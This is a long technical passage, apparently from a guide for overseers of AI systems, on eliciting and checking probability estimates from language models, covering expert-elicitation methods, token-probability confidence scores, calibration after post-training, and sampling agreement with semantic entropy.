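Verifying checks whether the experts believe their own answers. The interviewer turns the probabilities into pairs of bets that ought to look equally attractive, and experts revise any probabilities they wouldn't act on. An overseer can run many more consistency checks like these on a model. But pointing out an inconsistency to a model changes its answers only within that conversation, while a person can apply the lesson to the next question. The overseer therefore has to include in every prompt anything the model should always take into account.

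The manual warns against sending experts a questionnaire, because answers given without an interviewer usually contain serious biases. A single prompt to a model is much like such a questionnaire, so the overseer has to do the interviewer's work beforehand, which is mostly deciding what the question means.

### A question that passes the clarity test

Staël von Holstein and Matheson check a definition by imagining that they put the question to a clairvoyant. The question is well defined if the clairvoyant could answer with a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails, because the clairvoyant would need to know the kind of wheat, the amount, the date, the exchange and whether to give the buying or selling price. Details are easy to miss. The manual's improved version gives the amount but not the kind of wheat, while the 1972 version specifies durum wheat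 but no amount.

Decision analysts now call this the clarity test and usually credit it to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. In a 1968 paper, Howard used the same imaginary clairvoyant for another purpose, to calculate the most a decision maker should pay for information about an uncertain quantity.

"Is this code change safe?" fails immediately. The clairvoyant would ask what the change should be safe from, for how long, and who decides. A usable version needs an event, a time limit, a fixed body of evidence and a judge. For the payment software, the prompt could read:

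> Using only the attached code change, its test results and the description of the payment service, estimate the probability of the following event. Suppose the change goes live on all production servers exactly as written. The event happens if at least one of these occurs within 14 days of going live: (a) the operations team undoes the change because of a fault in it; (b) an incident begins in which customers cannot pay, or in which their data is lost or exposed, and the incident review names this change as a cause. Undoing the change for any other reason does not count. On day 30 the release manager, who neither wrote nor approved the change, will read the incident log and the reviews and record "yes" or "no", relying on the log if a review is unfinished. Restate the event in your own words. List the ways it could happen and the reasons it might not. Then give the probability that it happens.

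The supposition at the start keeps the overseer's own decision from affecting the answer. Without it, a model could reasonably give a dangerous change a low probability of causing an incident because a reviewer would probably stop it. The manual gives a general rule that analysts should redefine any quantity that a decision can influence.

The time limit addresses a bias reported in the manual: people may give similar probabilities to a war within a month and a war within a year. The judge and the deadline ensure that every change that goes live gets a 0 or a 1, even if a review is late. The restatement shows the overseer which question the model has answered. The prompt gives no sample probability because the model might copy it.

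The company may also know that 3 of the last 100 changes to this service led to such an event. That base rate is good evidence and belongs in the attached material, but the model may simply repeat it. A model that replied "3%" every time might be well calibrated but would have no resolution. To check for this, the overseer can run the prompt on past changes, once with the base rate alone and once with the code as well. If the answers are the same, the code is not affecting the model's estimates.

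Making the question clear also makes it narrower. If someone hides a back door in the change and nobody notices it for a year, the outcome is "no". The overseer needs a separate question for that risk, with a different judge. For example, the question could be whether two named security reviewers, given eight hours each, would report a way to read customers' payment data. The reviewers could also miss something, so neither question gives the probability that the change is safe.

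### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

An interviewer tries to talk experts out of their overconfidence. Roger Cooke's classical model measures it instead, and gives overconfident experts less influence. The experts answer the real questions and also a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each quantity they give ranges rather than a single figure. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, give the weight of expert $i$ as

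$$w_i = \frac{\alpha_i\, C_i\, I_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, C_j\, I_j}$$

Here $C_i$ measures calibration and $I_i$ measures informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The factor $\alpha_i$ is 0 if the expert's calibration is below a cutoff and 1 otherwise, so the worst-calibrated experts may get zero weight.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the stated percentages by at least as much as the expert being scored. Suppose an expert gives quartiles for ten seed questions. The quartiles mark off four ranges, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values. If the ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 true values, the score is about 0.94. Suppose a second expert has five true values below the lowest quartile and five above the highest. This expert set the quartiles much too close together, and the score is about 0.003. To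 get the same weight as the first expert, the second would need an informativeness score about 300 times higher.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to three medical consultants who were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Expert 1 scored so badly on the ten seed questions that the experts' weights came out as 0, 0.52 and 0.48. The low score came from four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so the form of the questions moved Expert 1 from the largest weight to zero. Ten seed questions are also too few to measure calibration well. The paper cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

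Seed questions are the part of expert elicitation that transfers best to models, because a model can cheaply answer 1,546 of them and no consultant will. With a single model, the answers show whether its probabilities can be trusted at all and provide data for recalibrating them. With several models, or several ways of asking the same model, the answers can also determine how much weight to give each set of probabilities.

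The main danger is that the model has seen the answers in training. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) gave models a single row from each of 11 data sets, with the column names removed. GPT-3.5 identified six of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified five. Private records that postdate the model's training data are safer. For the code question, the natural seeds are the company's past changes, with the answers taken from its incident log.

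### Agreement in a group: SHELF and Delphi

Cooke's model combines the experts' answers with a formula, while in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) the experts meet and work out a joint answer. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how the drug company GSK used SHELF for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. After some training in probability, the experts review a dossier of evidence. Each then gives a judgment without seeing the others', which prevents them from following a colleague. They discuss their differences and try to agree on what a rational outsider who had heard the discussion would believe, so they can reach a joint answer without giving up their own opinions. If they still can't agree, GSK may record two answers with the reasons for each.

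A facilitator listens for wishful thinking, because experts on early trials tended to give the treatment effect they hoped to see. The discussion can also expose a badly chosen question. When one group was preparing a trial for children, an expert objected that the drug was unlikely to show a benefit in the patients they planned to enroll. Before anyone gave a number, the group agreed to study different patients.

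In the motor neurone study, SHELF scored slightly better than Cooke's weights on the logarithmic score, at 34.9 against 36.3 (lower is better), but Cooke's weights gave more accurate central estimates. The simple average of the three experts scored 37.3 and the best single expert 40.2. With three experts and ten questions, these differences mean little. The experts had also answered the same questions alone before they met, and on two questions their joint estimates improved because they had reconsidered the time period in the question.

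The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps experts apart. Each sends in an estimate with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank and personality. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026). Their paper, *Scalable Delphi*, replaces the experts and the facilitator with language models.

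An overseer can give a model the same dossier and keep the same written record. A model has no superiors to defer to, but a summary of what the others said may still sway it. A human panel's range of knowledge is harder to reproduce. The panel is useful because its members have seen different cases and make different mistakes, whereas five calls to one model all draw on the same training.

### Panels of simulated experts

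Early results were discouraging. In 2024 Selby and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, for the probability distributions that an expert might give. The prompts told the model to act as an expert, a non-expert or a conference of experts, with or without a SHELF-like procedure. Some variations had an effect, but changing the expert's branch of psychology made no noticeable difference. The answers varied more between models than between tasks. GPT-4's estimates of typical effect sizes in psychology, for instance, were about twice as large as those of most of the other models.

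The same study checked language-model answers about typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities against weather records. In many cases, a simple statistical model needed only about two observations to predict better than the language model's distribution.

Lorenz and Fritz got much better results with newer models, mainly GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They created a panel of five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, by giving the same model five different descriptions. They first tested the panel on the known success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The panel estimated one agent's success rate after seeing the other agents' results. Estimates from the two models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

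Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score of about 0.129 into a reliability term of 0.006, resolution of 0.040 and uncertainty of 0.163. The panels distinguished strong agents from weak ones, and miscalibration added little to their error. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and tasks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three task sets, so the estimates depended on that evidence. The personas' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

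This test used only one round, so the personas never saw a summary or revised their answers. Its results support averaging five differently worded prompts, but they don't show that the Delphi procedure works. Reruns of three human expert studies, on malware, ransomware and sea-level rise, did use two rounds, but nobody knows the true answers to their questions. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of two human panels by 5.0 points on average, while the human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In the sea-level study, both models' central estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human estimate.

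An unclear definition can lead forecasters to start from different figures. One question in the ransomware study asked about the average ransom in a successful attack. The information sheet gave a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The answer could therefore start from $550,000 or, if victims who pay nothing are included, from $165,000. The human experts used $550,000, as intended, but four of the five personas in each model's panel started from $165,000. Claude Opus 4.1's written explanations did not reveal this, and Lorenz and Fritz found the cause only by reading its reasoning. After they reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

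Exchanging opinions made this error worse. In the Claude panel, the only persona that read the question as intended had estimated $575,000. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after a summary reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and pointed out that the others might be answering a different question. An overseer who looked only at the final Claude estimates would have seen the panel moving towards agreement, but not that the agreement was about the wrong quantity.

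Agreement between personas is weak evidence. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing all five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

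If the errors of $n$ experts have the same variance and each pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. Five personas whose errors correlate at 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent experts, and a hundred of them are still worth about 1.1. Human panels are less independent than they look, too. Williams and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of at least 0.67 between experts, and at 0.67 five people are worth about 1.4.

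A hundred calls to one model can show how much its answers vary, but they can't remove an error that all the calls share. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by disagreement between different models, not by how closely the panel agrees at the end. Such comparisons are affordable, since rerunning the ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes with each.

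## Reading probabilities from the model's tokens

A model computes token probabilities whenever it writes, so an overseer with access to them can read them with almost no extra computation. It is harder to know what they are probabilities of. Researchers turn them into confidence scores in four main ways, and each score refers to a different event.

### Four scores and the events behind them

A multiple-choice question is the simplest case, because the whole answer can be a single letter and therefore a single token. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define the confidence in option $j$ as

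$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(j' \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(j \mid x)$ is the probability of the letter $j$ as the next token after the prompt $x$. Suppose B gets 0.54, the other three letters share 0.26, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens such as "The" that would begin a sentence. The raw probability of B is 0.54, and the normalized one is 0.54/0.80, or about 0.68. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* uses both versions. Many interfaces return only the few most probable tokens, so the sum may leave out some of the letters.

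The normalized figure is the probability that the model picks B, given that it picks one of the four letters. For a pretrained model this can be close to the probability that B is correct, since the letter that follows an exam question in ordinary text is usually the right one. But the four numbers add up to 1 even if every option is wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option with "none of the above" and found that accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against that option.

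A free-text answer usually has several tokens, and the basic score is the product of their probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.68. This is the probability that the model writes exactly that answer after the preceding text, so long answers tend to score low whether or not they are right. If the model reasons first, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts that reasoning as part of the preceding text.

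To remove the effect of length, researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(\hat{a}_t \mid x, r, \hat{a}_{<t})\right)^{1/L}$$

Here $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_L$ are the answer's tokens and $r$ is any reasoning before them. The same three tokens now give 0.88. This length-normalized score isn't the probability of any event. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.88, also scores 0.88, although the model would write that string only 28% of the time.

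Both scores depend on wording, because different spellings of one answer split the probability between them, as with the two names for Mongolia's capital. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) recovers some of the lost probability by adding the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front. This method works for one-word answers but misses other ways of phrasing the sentence. Listing the options in the prompt avoids the problem. Kadavath and colleagues call this crucial because they wouldn't expect calibrated probabilities without it. For open questions, an overseer can sample many answers and group them by meaning.

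Kadavath and colleagues introduced another way around the wording problem, called P(True), which is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked whether its own proposed answer is true. Two spellings of the same answer, such as "Ulaanbaatar" and "Ulan Bator", can both get 0.98. P(True) is still only the probability that the model labels the answer true, but that is much closer to what an overseer wants to know than the probability of a string.

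Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration considerably but improved AUROC less. Showing the model five sampled answers to the same question before asking about one of them also improved performance on short answers, with a smaller benefit for long answers such as computer programs. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people, perhaps because they tend to produce answers they already rate as plausible.

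Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. They added an extra output to the model and fitted it on trivia questions. On new trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On a task of completing passages from stories, the AUROC was only 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give. Training on more kinds of task, including the story task, lowered that Brier score to 0.108.

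The last of the four scores combines token probabilities with a stated probability. When a model writes "95%", it has also computed probabilities for the numbers it could have written instead. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, limits the choice to the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and computes

$$q_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{100} e^{f_j}}$$

where $f_i$ is the model's raw score for the number $i$. The weighted average $\sum_i q_i \, i/100$ can then replace the single number that the model happened to write.

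If the number takes two tokens, the overseer can average each digit separately, as Merdjanovska and colleagues do. For example, if the first digit is 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with 0.3 and 7 with 0.1, it averages 8.5 and contributes 85. If the second digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, it adds 4, so the total is 89 and the score is 0.89. This is an approximation, because the probabilities for the second digit depend on which first digit the model wrote, but the first digit affects the score far more. The score is the average of the probabilities the model might have stated, so, like a stated probability, it refers to the chance that the answer is correct.

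Digit weighting largely removes the problem of models reusing a handful of round numbers. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, it raised AUROC by 0.9 percentage points over ordinary stated probabilities and by 4.7 points over token probabilities. The improvement over stated probabilities is small, but digit weighting requires no extra calls to the model.

An overseer shouldn't expect the answer's token probabilities to agree with the probability the model states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence the model stated in the same run.

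### Calibration before and after post-training

In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probabilities the largest models assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

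OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training could undo this. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so post-training had made the model's probabilities less reliable without making it worse at answering.

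Some models' probabilities were less accurate than others'. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered medical licensing questions. The answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining produces calibration. The pretraining loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to each of many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the top answer would reduce the loss, so training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when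 no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training finds these improvements, and support that assumption with partial proofs and over 650 experiments.

Rewards and preference comparisons don't have this property. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, measuring confidence by agreement between sampled answers. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained with the same logarithmic score to imitate example answers. A version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated.

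Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model trained on their choices tends to put more than 70% of its probability on the favourite, and often nearly all of it. This tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Four open models trained on human preferences had ECEs of 14% to 20%. Xiao and colleagues chose these four for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent, so the figures are not typical of all post-trained models.

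Poor calibration matters less if the probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports that they do for multiple-choice questions. Miscalibration can also be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human preferences, and the same setting worked for three different tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two options become 0.86 and 0.14. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

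### Answer tokens after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models undergo more intensive reinforcement learning, typically with a reward for each final answer that a program verifies as correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, find that this makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding correctness alone doesn't produce calibration.

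Token probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons first, because the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 responses per question from three small Qwen3 models, which reasoned before choosing an option or labelling a text safe or unsafe. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the probabilities had almost no resolution. The smallest model was right on only about 67% of questions from a common-sense benchmark.

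To see where the certainty came from, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, which had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability very close to 1. It was copying the conclusion of whatever reasoning came before the answer. The answer token's probability therefore measures how likely the model is to write that answer after that reasoning, and is very weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

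Further training with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy but left the probabilities clustered near 1. On the common-sense benchmark, ECE was still 15% to 24%. Training the models to give the correct option directly lowered ECE to 6% to 9% but raised accuracy less. These directly trained models don't reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning. The experiments also cover only one model family, up to 8 billion parameters.

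Reading the probabilities at some other point doesn't easily solve the problem. Before the reasoning starts, the first token may just be the start of a sentence rather than an answer, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* notes that first-token scores don't measure the probability of the answer a model gives after reasoning. During the reasoning, an overseer could interrupt the model repeatedly and check how likely its eventual answer has become. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) did this with mathematics problems and found that the probability tends to jump from its level without reasoning to its final level. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for one of Google's Gemma 4 models, and after 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An interruption will therefore seldom find an intermediate probability.

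*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that token confidence is 3% to 20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning, so averaging over the reasoning tokens avoids the near-certainty of the answer. But the average also includes uncertainty about how to word each step, which is unrelated to correctness. P(True) is a better choice in principle because it comes from a new question about the finished answer. It still needs the same testing, because the model could reason at length about that question too and then write "True" with a probability near 1.

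### The text before the answer

Even when a model answers without reasoning first, the probability of its answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this affects comparisons between token scores and stated probabilities. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

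Asked for its best guess and the chance that the guess was correct, each model gave a short answer and a probability. Kim and Kang then computed the answer's length-normalized token score in three contexts, keeping the answer, the stated probability and the marking fixed. The bare context contained only the question followed by "Answer:". A slight variation moved "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The third context was the original one, in which the answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

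In the bare context, the ECEs of the token score and the stated probability differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the original prompt changed that gap by 0.287, so context mattered about as much as method. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which method had the lower ECE, by more than chance could easily explain.

The original prompt also improved the ranking, raising the token score's average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 combinations. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so token scores looked worse than stated probabilities without the original prompt and better with it.

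The average ECE of the token scores was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and after the original prompt (0.308), even though the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

Kim and Kang changed the prompt step by step to find the cause. Moving "Answer:" made little difference. An instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while also asking for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. The instruction probably helps because it removes most alternative wordings. Without it, a chat model would often reply with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even if the model would usually give that answer in some form.

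The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in pretrained models, where it improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 combinations. It was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options. The average ECE shift was then 0.071, and the effect never changed which method ranked answers better. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, with ECE shifts of 0.148 and 0.343 on the two multiple-choice sets. Overseers therefore get a more stable score if they can turn a question into a choice between letters, but they still need to check it for the model they are using.

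A recalibration function fitted in one context failed in the other. When Kim and Kang fitted a function on scores from the original prompt and applied it to scores from the bare context, the Brier score was 0.124 worse than with a function fitted in the bare context. In the reverse direction, it was 0.149 worse. A threshold for accepting answers has the same weakness, so the overseer should set it using the exact prompt the system will use.

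Stated probabilities also depended on wording. Kim and Kang inserted answers for the models to rate and found that, on trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. The models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

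The study covers short English answers without reasoning, and no closed models. Its checklist for anyone who reports such a comparison applies more widely:

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | Confirmation that the token score and the marking both refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | The full text before the answer, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts |
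| Combining tokens | The method, such as the geometric mean or the first token alone |
| Marking | The rule for counting an answer as correct, and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE |
| ECE calculation | The estimator and its groups |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap, naming a better method only where the intervals exclude zero |
| Supplied answers | The source and exact wording of any answer given to the model to rate |

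Some of these choices affect the ECE gap more than others. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Changing how ECE is calculated moved it by at most 0.027 on average. Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own is a mistake, because the score and the marking then apply to different answers. It moved the gap by 0.224 after the original prompt.

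### When the provider withholds the probabilities

Many of the newest commercial models don't return token probabilities, so an overseer can't use any of the four token scores, including digit weighting and P(True), with those models. Yaldiz and colleagues describe token probabilities as mostly accessible even through commercial interfaces, but they cite a 2023 source.

An overseer could instead show the closed model's answer to an open-weight model and read that model's P(True). The result is the open model's judgment and doesn't reveal how uncertain the closed model was. That judgment may also be weak if the closed model is more capable. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kim and Kang advise calibrating any such check on answers from the same source, so the overseer needs a set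 of the closed model's answers, marked right or wrong, before relying on the open model's scores.

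## Sampling many answers and measuring agreement

An overseer can measure sampling agreement even when a provider withholds token probabilities. This measure estimates how often the model would reach a given answer, regardless of wording. Researchers call it self-consistency, after a 2022 technique that samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer.

### Ten samples, step by step

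The overseer first chooses a temperature. A lower temperature raises agreement without adding to the model's knowledge, so the overseer shouldn't compare scores from different temperature settings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples at temperature 1, plus one at 0.1 as the answer to be graded.

Each sample needs its own call with the same prompt, so that the model can't copy its earlier answers.

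Suppose the question is when a broadcaster launched its digital service, and the ten samples give 1998 seven times, 1999 twice and 2001 once. Agreement is 0.7, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14$$

With so few samples, the long-run share of the answer "1998" could easily be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.89. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 samples.

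The formula gives a misleading standard error of 0 when all ten samples agree. A model that gives an answer 74% of the time will produce it ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Agreement also tends to be slightly too high when the leading answers are close, because the overseer picks the largest group after seeing the samples. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group will contain 62% of ten samples on average.

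Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used, takes all the groups into account:

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. If the three minority answers had been three different years, agreement would still be 0.7 but entropy would be 0.94. An overseer can use entropy directly to rank answers but not to estimate a risk, because it isn't a probability.

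Entropy estimated from ten samples is usually too low, because some rarer answers never appear. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't seen. One of the ten answers above occurs only once, which suggests that about 10% of the model's answers belong to groups that haven't appeared. An existing correction based on this idea, the Chao–Shen estimator, raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00. McCabe and colleagues developed their own version and compared it, the Chao–Shen estimate and the uncorrected estimate with the entropy from 100 samples. Theirs had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes another correction, notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

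### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can easily group answers that are letters or plain numbers by checking whether they are equal. Answers with units are harder to group, because "0.5 m" and "50 cm" should count as the same answer. For this reason, in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used a language model to group the answers to science problems.

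For free text, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent answers to a question about France's capital. GPT-3.5 checked whether each new answer and one member of each existing group implied each other, and an answer that matched no group started a new one.

This rule can be too strict. "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but not the reverse. In one case Farquhar and colleagues report, their method separated these two answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. If four of the seven "1998" samples in the example had given the full date, the groups would be 4, 3, 2 and 1. Agreement would fall to 0.4 and entropy would rise to 1.28. A rule loose enough to merge 1998 with 1999 would raise agreement to 0.9 and lower entropy to 0.33. Before sampling, the overseer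 should therefore decide how much detail matters, then use the same standard to group answers and to mark them.

If a long answer leads to a single conclusion, the overseer can extract it and ignore the rest. Müller and colleagues did this with answers that averaged up to 2,403 tokens on the hardest question set. A biography has no single conclusion, and a model that writes it again may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the entropy of the new answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. A method in *SelfCheck-Eval* that needs less computation compares word frequencies across resampled answers and treats unusual words as suspicious. It ignores word order,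 so it gives "France beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat France" the same score.

Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so the overseer groups sampled programs by behaviour, running them all on the same inputs and grouping those whose outputs match. If no input includes a leap year, programs that differ only in how they handle leap years will be grouped together, and measured agreement will be too high. Müller and colleagues leave code as an open question, so their results for science problems aren't evidence that agreement is calibrated for code.

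### Stable answers and right answers

Agreement measures how stable a model's answer is. Whether a stable answer is likely to be right depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer is the most common one, and agreement is 0.4, which equals the chance that any one attempt is right. But if the other 60% of attempts all make the same mistake, agreement is 0.6 and the most common answer is wrong.

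Even when errors are scattered across different answers, agreement can understate the chance that the most common answer is right. In this example, the right answer would nearly always be the most common in a large enough sample, although its share is only 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this when they sampled 50 answers per question from pretrained models that reasoned step by step about grade-school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right but often had a small share. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on a harder set made up mostly of competition problems. An overseer therefore can't assume that agreement will consistently overstate or consistently understate the chance that an answer is right.

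In an early test of ranking, Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The models, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against about 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. A version that used only answer counts performed about as well as one that also used token probabilities, so the method works with closed models.

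Müller and colleagues tested the calibration of four methods on longer and harder problems. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 open-weight models, with ten samples per prompt, and found that only agreement was well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as right or wrong, and agreement measured how consistent those judgments were. A model that rejected every option would still get 75% of its judgments right, so good calibration here doesn't show that agreement gives the chance that a chosen answer is right. The arithmetic and science problems with open numerical answers test this more closely, and agreement was well calibrated on them too.

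Low agreement doesn't always indicate an error either. A model asked to name a city on the Rhine might say Cologne, Basel or Strasbourg, all of which are correct. Müller and colleagues list questions with several right answers, repeated errors and faulty grouping among the conditions that can make agreement an unreliable sign of correctness.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

Agreement is a poor way to get the probability of an event, even from a model that has a good estimate of it. Suppose a model internally estimates a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and the overseer asks for a yes or a no. To maximize accuracy, the model should answer yes every time, so ten samples would have an agreement of 1.0. If the estimate is right, a forecast of 1.0 has an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.60.

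Reasoning may introduce some variation, but the share of "yes" answers still won't match the estimate. Suppose the model's estimates of the chance of rain are normally distributed around 60% across chains of reasoning, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and it answers "yes" whenever the estimate is above 50%. About 89% of the answers will be "yes". If the standard deviation is 4 points, over 99% will be. The share depends on how much the estimates vary as well as on their average.

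*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) found a similar gap on tasks with several correct answers. Models that chose fairly consistently among them could still assign substantial probability to the alternatives. For a forecast, the overseer should ask for a probability in every sample and average the numbers instead of counting yes answers.

### How many samples to pay for

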